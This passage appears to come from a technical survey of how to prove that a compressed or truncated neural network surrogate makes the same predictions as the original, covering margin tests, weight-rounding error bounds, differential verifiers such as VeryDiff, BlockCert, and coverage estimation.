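The ranges depend only on *M*, so they need to be computed only once for any number of hidden vectors. For *n* vectors, *m* hidden units and *p* classes, the work grows as *nm* + *mp*, whereas computing all the outputs takes *nmp* multiplications. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, one route runs from the last input token to the logits without passing through attention. It has 64 possible tokens, 32 hidden dimensions and 64 outputs. Computing all of its logits takes 131,072 multiplications, but the trick reads only 4,096 matrix entries. Their shorter proofs use only this route's spread, and bounding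 that spread with the trick is the finer argument that made their accuracy guarantee non-vacuous.

If the vectors resemble one another, we can tighten the bound by splitting each *u* into the average vector and a deviation from it. We compute the spread of the average's output exactly and apply the trick only to the deviation. The two parts add up to a valid bound, and the trick, which is the loose step, no longer applies to large entries common to all the vectors.

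Gross and colleagues also tried several ways of bounding a matrix of errors in one trained model's attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives each input token. These scores pass through a softmax, as logits do, so again only differences within a row matter. The error matrix was a product of four matrices from which they had already removed the leading components.

| Method | Bound on the largest difference within a row |
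|---|---|
| Multiply out the four matrices and measure | under 1.85 (the true value) |
| Max row-diff, after removing two leading components from each matrix | 5.67 |
| Max row-diff on the product | 7.94 |
| √2 times the largest singular value of the product | about 10.7 |
| √2 times the product of the four largest singular values | about 43 |
| Max row-diff applied repeatedly, one matrix at a time | 97.06 |
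| √2 times the product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes little compute, but the last line shows how loose the resulting bound can be. The √2 in the table is the factor derived above, because the largest singular value of a matrix limits the length of each of its rows. Subtracting averages didn't help in this case, giving 8.05 instead of 7.94, because removing the leading components earlier had left almost no average to subtract.

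The largest entry of the error matrix was just over 1, so the equivalent of 2ε is a little over 2, while the true spread was just under 1.85. Measuring the spread exactly would therefore have lowered the bound by only about a tenth. Errors that look like noise have little common shift to cancel, so for them the trick is useful mainly because it takes less computation than multiplying the matrices out.

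### A bilinear layer worked through

A bilinear layer makes the difference between separate and pairwise bounds easy to see. Let $x^\top Q_i x$ be the logit of class *i*, and let $R_i$ be the part of $Q_i$ that the truncated surrogate drops, so that the error on class *i* is $x^\top R_i x$. If $\mu_i$ is the largest dropped eigenvalue in absolute value, then

$$|e_i(x)| \le \mu_i \|x\|^2.$$

Bounding the classes separately, rival *j* can gain at most $(\mu_a + \mu_j)\|x\|^2$ on the leader. The alternative is to subtract the remainders before bounding:

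$$e_j - e_a = x^\top (R_j - R_a)\, x \le \kappa_{aj} \|x\|^2,$$

where $\kappa_{aj}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $R_j - R_a$. It is never more than $\mu_a + \mu_j$.

Suppose that the truncation drops two directions for both A and B, called *p* and *q* and at right angles to each other, with these eigenvalues:

| | along *p* | along *q* |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B minus A | 0.75 | 0.25 |

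The largest dropped eigenvalue is 0.5 for each class. If the squared length of *x* is 2, each logit may be off by 1.0, so the 2ε threshold is 2.0. The difference between the remainders has largest eigenvalue 0.75, which gives a pairwise bound of 1.5. The running example's margin of 1.8 therefore passes the pairwise test but not the 2ε test. If C's largest dropped eigenvalue is also no more than 0.5, A's margin over C is large enough to pass. The separate bounds are looser because they assume that A loses as much as it can, which needs an *x* along *p*, and that B gains as much as it can, which needs an *x* along *q*, and no input can do both.

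The signs of the dropped eigenvalues can improve the test with less computation. If A's truncation drops only positive eigenvalues, the true logit of A can't be lower than the surrogate's. Only the rival's error then matters, so the threshold is at most $\mu_j \|x\|^2$, which is half of 2ε when the two classes have equal $\mu$. This doesn't help here because A's truncation drops an eigenvalue of −0.5.

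In real models, the classes rarely share eigenvectors as they do in the table. Pearce and colleagues note that eigenvectors for different digits can overlap considerably without coinciding. The eigenvalues of $R_j - R_a$ therefore can't be computed from those of the two remainders alone, so each pair needs its own eigendecomposition.

With only two classes, it is simpler to subtract one logit from the other before truncating. Pearce and colleagues did this for a network that labels an image "True" if it resembles a particular handwritten 1 or that image's photographic negative, and "False" otherwise. They decomposed the difference between the two outputs because, they argued, it is the only meaningful direction before the softmax. They found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. A surrogate that keeps the large term has a single threshold, the largest dropped eigenvalue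 of the difference matrix times $\|x\|^2$. With more classes, an engineer can subtract the average of all the matrices $Q_i$ from each before truncating. This changes no prediction because it shifts all of *f*'s logits equally, and it shrinks the remainders if the classes have a lot in common.

### Why the size of the input drops out

Doubling *x* multiplies every quadratic form by four. The surrogate's margin grows by that factor, and so do $\|x\|^2$ and every bound proportional to it. In the running example the logits become (20.0, 12.8, 4.0), the margin is 7.2 and the pairwise bound is 6.0. The margin is 1.2 times the bound, as before. Dividing the test by $\|x\|^2$ makes this plain:

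$$\frac{g_a(x) - g_j(x)}{\|x\|^2} > \kappa_{aj},$$

and the left-hand side depends only on the direction of *x*.

Making an image brighter therefore can't make a failing input pass the test if the vector entering the layer scales with the image. Doubling the input raises the softmax probability *g* gives A from 84.5% to more than 99.9%, but the margin of 7.2 is still below the 2ε threshold, which has risen to 8.0. High confidence in such a network may be due only to a long input vector.

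Linear and constant terms break this symmetry. A bilinear layer with biases computes the entrywise product $(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c)$, which expands into a quadratic term, a term linear in $x$ and the constant $b \odot c$. If the surrogate keeps the linear and constant terms exactly and truncates only the quadratic one, the error still scales with $\|x\|^2$ but the margin doesn't.

Suppose a constant term adds 0.5 to A's lead in both networks. At the original input the margin is 2.3, which exceeds the 2ε threshold of 2.0, so the test passes. Doubling the input raises the margin to 7.7 but the threshold to 8.0, so the test fails. The test passes for inputs up to about 1.6 times the original length, so in this case shorter inputs are easier to certify. Pearce and colleagues trained most of their models without biases and saw no loss of performance, but the True/False classifier benefited greatly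 from a bias because it has to compare a similarity with a learned cut-off.

### The cost of one bound per pair

Ten digits make 45 pairs, and computing a largest eigenvalue for each is easy. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. One of the small language models that Pearce and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which makes about 8.4 million pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes about 1.25 billion.

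Few of these pairs matter at any one input. The surrogate identifies the leader *a*, and rivals more than 2ε behind it need no further check. If the remainders $R_i$ are available, the test can compute pairwise bounds only between *a* and the remaining rivals. The test never runs *f*, but the device that runs the surrogate has to store information derived from the original's weights, which may defeat the purpose of compressing the network.

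A compromise uses one bound per class, measured from a reference matrix such as the average $\bar R$ of all the remainders. Let $\nu_i$ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of $R_i - \bar R$. The reference cancels when one error is subtracted from another, so rival *j* can gain at most $(\nu_a + \nu_j)\|x\|^2$. If A and B in the table above were the only classes, each ν would be 0.375 and their sum 0.75, the same as the pairwise value. With many classes, the sum is usually larger than $\kappa_{aj}$, and it improves on the separate bounds only if the remainders share a component that the reference removes.

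## Where the error bound comes from

The margin theorem takes ε as given, and a useful ε must cover inputs on which nobody has run *f*. One can compute such a bound from the two networks' weights, for every input in a bounded domain, or get one from a verifier, a program that bounds two networks' outputs over a region of inputs. Many people instead measure the errors on sample inputs and treat the largest as if it were a bound.

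We can compare these methods on a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(1.03*x*). One of its logits is the first neuron's output minus the second's. Rounding the weights to one decimal place turns each 1.03 into 1.0. Both hidden neurons are then off by 0.03*x*, but the errors cancel in the subtraction, so the logit doesn't change.

### Bounds from the weights alone

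The domain has to be bounded because the network multiplies every weight error by an input. In the tiny network, a hidden neuron is off by at most 0.03 when *x* is at most 1, but by 30 when *x* is 1,000. Images are bounded because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A single ε for that domain must be at least as large as the worst error on any possible arrangement of pixels, including random static. The bilinear layer in the previous section had a bound proportional to $\|x\|^2$, which holds for every input but gives a single number only if the length of *x* is limited.

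Šíma and Vidnerová, in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a bound for ReLU networks that allows any method of rounding. It works forward through the layers:

1. Find the range of each neuron's output over the whole domain. The largest possible value comes from setting inputs with positive weights to their maximum and inputs with negative weights to their minimum.
2. Bound the error in each neuron's weighted sum. Let $w_i$ be an original weight, $\tilde w_i = w_i + \delta_i$ the rounded one, and $y_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ the values that arrive through it in the two networks. The error is $\sum_i \delta_i y_i + \sum_i \tilde w_i (\tilde y_i - y_i)$. The first sum is the error that this layer introduces, and the second passes on errors from earlier layers. The bound takes the worst case of every term separately.
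3. Carry the result through the ReLU, which can't enlarge an error, and start on the next layer.

For the tiny network, step 2 bounds each hidden neuron's error between 0 and 0.03. The calculation then allows for one neuron having the full error while the other has none, so the bound on the logit error is 0.03, although the true logit error is always zero.

The bound is far too pessimistic for larger networks. Šíma and Vidnerová trained a classifier of MNIST digits with hidden layers of 2,000 and 1,000 neurons and rounded its weights to 16 bits. The widest error range the bound allowed was about ±0.016 in the first layer, ±2.7 in the second and ±85 at the logits. With ε = 85, a prediction is certified only if its margin exceeds 170, which would make the top class $e^{170}$ times as likely as the runner-up, so the bound certifies nothing in practice. The measured errors, summed over the ten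 logits, were at most 0.033 for every one of the 70,000 MNIST images.

A cleverer algorithm could improve the bound, but Šíma and Vidnerová prove that finding the true maximum is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. They start from a puzzle that is known to be NP-complete: given many groups of three true-or-false variables, decide whether some assignment makes exactly one variable in each group true. For one group, the expression

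$$R(x_1 - x_2 - x_3) + R(x_2 - x_1 - x_3) + R(x_3 - x_1 - x_2),$$

where *R* is ReLU, equals 1 if one variable is 1 and the others are 0, and is smaller everywhere else between 0 and 1. A network that adds up these expressions over all the groups reaches its highest possible output only if the puzzle has a solution. Now round all its output weights to zero. The rounded network always outputs zero, so the rounding error equals the original network's output, and anyone who could find the largest error could solve the puzzle.

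Checking the extreme values of each input isn't enough either. The function $R(x - R(2x - 1))$ is 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 but 0.5 at *x* = 0.5.

### The largest error around a data point

Šíma and Vidnerová's alternative, AppMax, computes the exact maximum error on small regions around known inputs. It uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as none of its ReLUs switches on or off.

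1. Run both networks on a data point and record which ReLUs are on. Also record which logits are too high in the rounded network and which are too low.
2. Holding this pattern fixed, write every neuron in both networks as a linear function of the input.
3. Describe the set of inputs that share the pattern. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality, so the set is a convex polytope, a many-sided region with flat faces.
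4. The total logit error is linear on this polytope, so a linear program, a standard and efficiently solvable type of optimisation, can find its maximum.

AppMax gives the sum of the absolute errors over all the logits. Because $e_j - e_a \le |e_j| + |e_a|$, these errors can reduce the lead of the top class $a$ over any other class $j$ by at most that sum, so the margin test can use the sum as its threshold without doubling it.

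For the classifier described above, Šíma and Vidnerová compared the largest error at 10,000 images with the largest error in the polytopes around them:

| Bits per weight | Test accuracy | Largest error at the images | Largest error in the polytopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.30% | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 98.30% | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 98.30% | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 98.30% | 40.4 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 24.85% | 301 | 479 |

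Within a short distance of the images, the error is roughly two to four times the largest measured value, so using a measured maximum as ε underestimates it. In the table, the summed error at 6 bits averages 10.2 over the images, but accuracy is the same as with the original 32-bit weights. Most of these errors evidently leave the correct class with the highest logit, and a margin test that used them would probably reject many inputs on which the two networks agree.

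In a second experiment with a convolutional network, the two maxima were almost equal, at 0.0135 and 0.0148. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the authors attribute it to the network's larger number of neurons, which cut the input space into smaller polytopes, so AppMax searched a smaller region around each image.

Apart from numerical error in the solver, AppMax's result is proved for every input in each polytope. It doesn't extend to inputs elsewhere, and 70,000 polytopes cover very little of a 784-dimensional space. It is also hard to use at run time, because checking whether a new image lies in a covered polytope means checking every ReLU in both networks, which takes about as much work as running *f*. Šíma and Vidnerová propose it for comparing ways of approximating a network. They found little improvement from using tens of thousands of images, so a sample is enough for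 that purpose. Each image took about 8 seconds for the first network and 250 seconds for the convolutional one.

### Following the difference through the layers

A verifier can cover a whole region at once, even if ReLUs switch on and off inside it. General-purpose verifiers can do this by treating *f* and *g* as one large network with a shared input. They then have to approximate the ReLUs in *f* and *g* separately, and the approximation errors add up even if the two networks are nearly identical.

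Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced a remedy, differential verification, in their 2020 tool ReluDiff. ReluDiff bounds both the values of the neurons and the difference between corresponding neurons at every layer. In the tiny network, a hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1.03 in *f* and between 0 and 1 in *g*. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.03, but computing the difference directly gives 0.03*x*, which is at most 0.03.

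NeuroDiff, their faster successor to ReluDiff, appeared later that year. Teuber and colleagues found that its code checks the change in only one output, usually the predicted class. A margin test also needs a limit on how much the other classes' outputs can increase.

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, combines the idea with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. The input *x* of the tiny network becomes 0.5 + 0.5*u*, where *u* is one of these unknowns. A quantity's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so *x* ranges from 0 to 1. VeryDiff passes three zonotopes through the layers together, one for *f*, one for *g* and one for their difference, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input.

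**Linear layers.** If *f* computes $W_1 y_1 + b_1$ and *g* computes $W_2 y_2 + b_2$, the new difference is

$$W_1 (y_1 - y_2) + (W_1 - W_2)\, y_2 + (b_1 - b_2).$$

The zonotope has the same two parts as the weights-only bound, a difference carried over from earlier layers and a new one due to the weights, but it also tracks which unknown each part came from. Both hidden neurons in the tiny network have the difference 0.015 + 0.015*u*, with the same unknown *u*, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero.

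**ReLU layers in one network.** A neuron that is on throughout the region passes its input through unchanged, and one that is off throughout outputs zero. If a neuron can be on or off within the region, VeryDiff approximates it by a straight line and adds a new unknown to cover the error. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the approximation is 0.75 times the input plus 0.375, with an error of at most 0.375 in either direction.

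At a ReLU layer, each of the two corresponding neurons can be always on, always off or undecided, which makes nine cases. The difference between the neurons passes through unchanged if both are always on and becomes zero if both are always off. Six of the nine cases follow from what VeryDiff has already computed. The other three, in which one neuron is undecided and the other is undecided or always on, need a new unknown.

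The case where both neurons are undecided shows what the third zonotope adds. Suppose *f* and *g* have an identical neuron whose input lies between −1 and 3. Approximating it separately in each network introduces two unrelated errors of ±0.375, so the difference could appear to be as large as 0.75. But the difference between two ReLU outputs always lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. The inputs are identical here, so the difference is zero.

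After the last layer, each logit's range in the difference zonotope gives a proven limit on that logit's error, and the largest limit is ε. If ε is too large to be useful, VeryDiff splits the region in half along the input that seems to have the most influence and repeats the analysis on each half. Smaller regions have tighter ranges and fewer undecided neurons. Subtracting the zonotope for the leader's error from the one for a rival's error also gives a pairwise bound like those in the previous section.

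VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence for 352 of 701 queries about MNIST classifiers that had lost 5% of their neurons. Each query set ε = 1.0 and covered a region around one image, allowing either a small change to every pixel or any change to a few of them. With the same limit of two minutes per query, the state-of-the-art general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175. By the margin theorem, each proof certifies every image in its region that has a surrogate margin above 2.0. Tracking the difference between the networks also helped when they had lost 21% or 51% of their weights and then been trained further. VeryDiff proved 484 queries on these networks, compared with 106 when it analysed the two networks separately.

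These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues point out that no available equivalence verifier, including theirs, comes with a principled argument that the computer's rounding errors can't invalidate its result. This matters little if ε is 1.0, but it could matter if the surrogate differs from *f* only by fine rounding.

### Why difference bounds don't prove top-1 equivalence

The difference zonotope didn't help with top-1 equivalence on MNIST, because the top class and another class may be nearly tied somewhere in the region. A difference bound could prove equivalence there only if it showed that the gap between the two classes' scores is never smaller in the second network than in the first, which is unlikely for two networks that differ at all.

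VeryDiff does prove top-1 equivalence on many regions, by using the separate networks' zonotopes to show that the same class has the largest logit throughout the region in both networks. This proof doesn't require a bound on the difference between the logits, so computing the difference zonotope only takes time away from splitting the region, which is why the number of proofs fell slightly. Teuber and colleagues argue that every form of differential verification has this limitation, whatever shapes it uses to describe the outputs.

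The proof that the problem is coNP-complete uses an original network with a constant margin. It starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a list of strict inequalities. The original network outputs a number plus 1 and the same number minus 1, so it always predicts the first class with a margin of 2. The second network computes *d*, the amount by which the worst inequality fails, and outputs *d* and −*d*. It predicts the second class only when *d* is negative, meaning that the input satisfies every inequality. Finding an input on which the two networks disagree is therefore the same as finding one that satisfies every inequality, and proving that the networks never disagree is just as hard.

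On large regions, top-1 equivalence is usually false anyway, because pruning almost always changes some predictions.

### Confidence as a margin

Teuber and colleagues therefore ask for less. They call the remedy described earlier δ-top-1 equivalence: the two networks must agree only where the reference network's confidence in its top class is at least δ, which guarantees a margin of at least $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$. A known ε needs a margin above 2ε, and solving $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta)) = 2\varepsilon$ for δ gives the confidence that guarantees it:

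$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\varepsilon}}.$$

| ε | Margin threshold | Confidence that guarantees the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.9999999 |

The conversion is exact for two classes and conservative for more. For δ = 0.9 the margin is 2.20, but with ten classes a prediction with that margin can have a confidence as low as 50%, because each of the nine other classes can have a ninth of the top class's probability.

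VeryDiff uses the margin in a linear program. For each pair of classes *a* and *j*, it maximizes $g_j - g_a$ over the region, subject to two constraints: *a* leads every other class in *f* by at least $t = \ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$, and the outputs of *f* and *g* differ by no more than the difference zonotope allows. If the maximum is not positive for any pair, *g* never ranks another class above *a* where *f* is confident. For example, if *j* can gain at most 0.5 on *a* and *a* leads by at least 2.20 in *f*, then *a* still leads by at least 1.70 in *g*.

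Since the program contains a margin and no softmax, a successful run proves that the networks agree wherever *f*'s margin is at least *t*, including inputs where its confidence is below δ. This is stronger than δ-top-1 equivalence, so the program sometimes finds a disagreement at an input where *f* has the required margin but not the required confidence. Adding the confidence condition doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues show that δ-top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard by the same construction, with the first network's constant margin set to *t*.

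Someone who runs only the surrogate doesn't know how confident *f* is. Swapping the two networks in the definition, so that *g* is the reference, solves this problem. The property then guarantees that *f* agrees with *g* wherever *g* is confident, and an engineer can check *g*'s confidence at run time. Both versions hold even if confidence is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. However, if a network is overconfident, both networks will be wrong on more of the inputs the proof covers.

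### The particle-jet benchmark

Teuber and colleagues mainly tested δ-top-1 equivalence on a task from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where a classifier on custom hardware might have to sort sprays of particles, called jets, into five types under strict time limits. They trained four small networks with 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons, removed 10% to 50% of the neurons, and trained the results a little further, which gave 40 pruned networks. They then ran 1,600 queries, seeking proofs on boxes that extended between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations around the average input, with δ at 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to $1 - 10^{-7}$.

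For 1,427 of the 1,600 queries, VeryDiff found an input on which the reference network was confident enough and the pruned network disagreed, so the properties in those queries are false. This isn't surprising, since some of the pruned networks had fallen from about 75% accuracy to between 35% and 55%. Of the remaining 173 queries, VeryDiff certified 77 within ten minutes each, and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

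VeryDiff certified 73 queries without the difference zonotope, only four fewer than with it, so most of this advantage came from elsewhere. The difference zonotope mostly saved time, and it helped most at moderate thresholds. For one network with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds with the difference zonotope, while the version without it had certified only 19% of the box when it ran out of time. The queries that only the simpler version solved were at $\delta = 1 - 10^{-7}$.

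Some of the guarantees are very weak. α,β-CROWN obtained a guarantee for 10 of the 40 networks. VeryDiff proved a stronger guarantee for seven of them and the same one for the other three, where both tools could prove agreement only at $\delta = 1 - 10^{-7}$. That corresponds to a margin of about 16, the margin that ε = 8 would give, and it covers only inputs for which the reference network assigns its top class about ten million times the probability of all the others combined.

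The difference zonotope helped more on a second benchmark, which involved distinguishing two varieties of rice using seven measurements. For networks that had been pruned but not retrained, VeryDiff certified 236 queries with it and 200 without it. After pruning and retraining, the counts were 347 and 339. Retraining moves the two networks' weights further apart, and the benefit shrank as the total weight difference grew. The benefit was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, because approximation errors accumulate with depth.

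### Local implication

Top-1 equivalence requires *f* and *g* to predict the same class at every input. Local implication is weaker. On a region where the correct class is *c*, *f* implies *g* if *g* predicts *c* at every input where *f* does. Compression then hasn't broken any of *f*'s correct answers in the region, though *g* may still differ from *f* where *f* is wrong. For ten classes, checking local implication takes nine linear programs, one for each rival of *c*, compared with 90 for top-1 equivalence.

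The classification version of AppMax looks for violations of this property, although Šíma and Vidnerová don't use the term. For an image that the original network assigns to class *c*, it considers the inputs in the surrounding polytope that the original also assigns to *c*. Nine linear programs search these inputs for one where the rounded network scores another class at least as high as *c*. Both networks are linear on the polytope, so if the search finds nothing, the rounded network also assigns all of these inputs to *c*.

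Šíma and Vidnerová found a violation in the polytopes around 91% of 5,000 images with 16-bit weights. (They print 0.91 and call it a percentage, but 0.91% of 5,000 would be 45.5 images.) The share was almost the same at every precision, falling only to 89% with 4-bit weights. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes the logits, so such a high share shows that the polytopes usually reach a decision boundary. At the worst inputs they found at 16 bits, both networks gave *c* and its rival an average probability of 28% each, so the violations were near-ties. At 4 bits the networks clearly disagreed. On average, the original gave *c* 57% and the rival 16%, while the rounded network gave *c* 8% and the rival 44%.

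Requiring a margin removes the near-ties. In the 16-bit experiment on all 70,000 images, the summed logit error stayed below 0.1 throughout every polytope, so the rounded network gives the same answer as the original at every point in those polytopes where the original's margin is above 0.1.

### Measured errors and BlockCert

None of these methods yet covers a language model of practical size, so people who build surrogates for language models tend to measure the error instead. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) packages such measurements as files that other people can check. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which updates a vector for every token of the text. For each block, BlockCert stores a surrogate, runs it on the recorded inputs of the original block, and saves the largest error over all the tokens, in Euclidean norm. The certificate also contains cryptographic hashes of the files,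 so anyone can confirm they have the same files and rerun the comparison.

A theorem combines the errors of the blocks. Suppose that surrogate block *i* is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the original block on every possible input, and that both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_i$, which means that they magnify a change in their input by at most that factor. An error arriving at block *i* then grows by a factor of at most $L_i$, and the block adds at most $\varepsilon_i$ of its own. Repeating this through all *n* blocks gives a limit on the error in the final vector,

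$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j.$$

If two blocks have errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and the second has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the error in the final vector is at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Andric checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The row differences in the previous section convert this limit into a limit on the logits if *f* and *g* share their output weights and apply no other operation between the final vector and the logits.

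Lean checked that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for any real model. Nobody has shown that they hold for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. Andric set each $\varepsilon_i$ to the largest error on ten test prompts totaling 251 tokens, but the theorem needs a limit that holds for every input. Some of the Lipschitz constants are only partly proven. For five blocks, a verifier bounded the sublayer that processes each token separately, within a ball of radius 1.

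Even if the assumptions held, the error bound would be too large to be useful. The blocks' Lipschitz bounds range from about 160,000 to 600,000. The error at block 5 is only 0.0066, but the bounds Andric lists for three later blocks would alone multiply it by about $10^{16}$. The largest error he observed in any layer of the combined model was 2.13.

Each surrogate in BlockCert's experiments contains the original block's weights, copied without change and run by separate code, so it isn't a simplification, and its errors come from numerical differences between the two implementations. A truncated or pruned block would have larger errors, and BlockCert's figures don't show how large. BlockCert also uses "certified" in a weaker sense than the rest of this literature. It certifies a block if at least 94% of the tokens have an error of at most 0.01 and the effect on the model's loss is small,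 so a certified block can exceed that error on some tokens even within the test prompts. Block 15's largest error was 0.024.

A BlockCert certificate establishes the errors that particular files give on particular prompts. This is useful for auditing a claim about a surrogate, and Andric describes it as evidence about the recorded prompts, not a guarantee for others. There is some evidence that the errors are stable across prompts. When he measured them on four short prompts and then on ten varied ones, the average error rose from 0.00169 to 0.00176 at block 0 and fell from 0.027 to 0.024 at block 15. The combined model also predicted the same next token as the original on a handful of other prompts.

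A model-editing experiment suggests how pessimistic the Lipschitz bounds are. Andric scaled one part of block 15 down to a third of its strength, which changed the block's output by up to 4.26. By the end of the model, the change had grown to at most 42.2 on the recorded inputs, a factor of about 10 over six blocks. The Lipschitz bound for block 20 alone allows a factor of 490,000.

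## What fraction of inputs the test certifies

Coverage, the fraction of inputs the test certifies, depends on both the error bound ε and the size of the surrogate's margins. When ε is 1, the test certifies most inputs if the margins are usually around 6, but leaves most uncertified if they are usually around 1. An engineer who already has ε can estimate coverage by running only the surrogate.

### The coverage curve

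Suppose that inputs come from a distribution *D*. The coverage at ε is the probability that a random input passes the margin test:

$$C(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\, m_g(x) > 2\varepsilon \,\big].$$

The coverage curve plots the certified share of inputs against ε. At ε = 0, it equals the share of inputs on which *g* has a single top class. It never rises as ε grows, and it reaches zero when 2ε equals the largest margin.

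Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, sorted 32,640 predictions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, by their margins. They were studying rounding errors, but their counts also give the coverage curve that this model would have as a surrogate:

| Margin at least | Share of predictions | Certified for any ε below |
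|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 82.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 68.2% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25.0% | 1 |

At ε = 1, the test cannot certify three quarters of these predictions. Near ε = 0, the certified fraction falls at a rate of twice the density of margins at zero, because raising ε by 0.01 raises the threshold by 0.02, and the test no longer certifies inputs whose margins lie between the old and new thresholds.

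If the bound varies with the input, coverage is the share of inputs for which $m_g(x)/\varepsilon(x)$ is greater than 2. For the pairwise test, coverage is the share of inputs for which $(g_a - g_j)/B_{aj}$ is greater than 1 for every rival *j* with a positive bound, and $g_a$ is greater than $g_j$ for every rival whose bound is zero.

### Only the ratio of error to margin matters

Multiplying every logit of both networks by the same positive constant multiplies the margins and the errors by that constant, so the same inputs pass the test. The running example has a margin of 1.8 and, with ε = 0.6, a threshold of 1.2. Making both networks' logits ten times as large raises these to 18 and 12. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) similarly proves that, for a decoder that turns vectors into tokens, scaling the logits multiplies the margins and the Lipschitz constants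 by the same factor and changes no token.

An ε of 0.5 therefore means little without a comparison to the margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty make this comparison for rounding errors in six small models, dividing the 99.9th percentile of the change in each model's margin by its median margin. The ratio runs from 0.29 for OPT-350M to 3.13 for Pythia-410M. Because Pythia's median margin is less than a third of the 99.9th percentile change, a threshold set at that percentile would leave well over half of its predictions uncertified.

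Softmax confidence changes with the scale of the logits, so a confidence threshold that works for one model may be far too strict or too lax for another.

Rescaling only one of the networks does change the coverage. Suppose every logit of *f* is 1.5 times the corresponding logit of *g*. In the running example, *f* then has logits (7.5, 4.8, 1.5), the largest error is 2.5, and *g*'s margin of 1.8 is well below the threshold of 5.0. Yet the two networks agree on every input, and multiplying *g*'s logits by 1.5 reduces ε to zero. Fitting a single positive scale factor to the surrogate before computing ε is therefore worthwhile, since it takes almost no compute and can't change any of *g*'s predictions.

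### Estimating coverage from samples

Coverage depends on the distribution of inputs, even when ε is computed from the weights alone and holds on the whole domain. If all arrangements of pixels were equally likely, nearly every image would be static, and coverage on static doesn't matter to someone who uses the network to read postcodes.

The choice of input distribution can affect coverage more than the choice of model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often the margin reached 4, the threshold for certification at ε = 2. Base models (trained only to continue text) reached it on 12–21% of steps when predicting unseen prose, and a model with 7 billion parameters did little better than one with 350 million. A small instruction-tuned model answering maths questions reached it on 59.1% of steps. The kind of model and the text both changed, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

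To estimate coverage, draw *n* inputs from the distribution, run *g* on each, and count the *k* that pass. The estimate is $\hat p = k/n$, and the Wilson score interval gives its uncertainty:

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right),$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 930 of 1,000 images pass, the coverage is between 91.2% and 94.4%. The uncertainty concerns only the share. Each of the 930 certificates is a proof.

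Estimating a share to a given precision takes the most samples when the share is near 50%. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023), which estimates proportions to reuse robustness certificates on compressed networks, reports that an error of half a percentage point at 99% confidence requires 41,500 samples when the true share is 5% and 216,900 when it is 50%. The usual normal approximation gives smaller numbers, about 12,600 and 66,300, but nearly the same ratio. A share of 95% requires as many samples as one of 5%.

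The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the estimated curve is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ of the true one at every ε at once. With n = 10,000 inputs and α = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee applies to one surrogate fixed in advance, so someone who tries twenty surrogates and keeps the best needs a fresh sample to evaluate that surrogate.

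For language models, the independent unit is the document, because predictions within one text resemble each other. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole sequences.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, first fix a set of predictions, then use the margins to decide which output weights an engineer may zero or flip in sign, so that every permitted combination of edits preserves all of those predictions. Coverage on the chosen set is therefore 100%, but margins on new text may be smaller. They test new text with *n* independent probes. If no probe shows a changed prediction, then with confidence 1 − η the chance of a change on new text is at most $1 - \eta^{1/n}$. For 300 probes and η = 0.05, this is 1.0%.

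### The inputs that fail

When one ε applies to the whole domain, passing depends only on the margin, so the inputs that fail are exactly those on which *g* comes closest to a tie. With ε = 0.5, an input fails when *g* gives the top class at most 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up. A coverage of 90% leaves out the 10% of inputs with the smallest margins, so the certified inputs are not a sound basis for conclusions about the rest.

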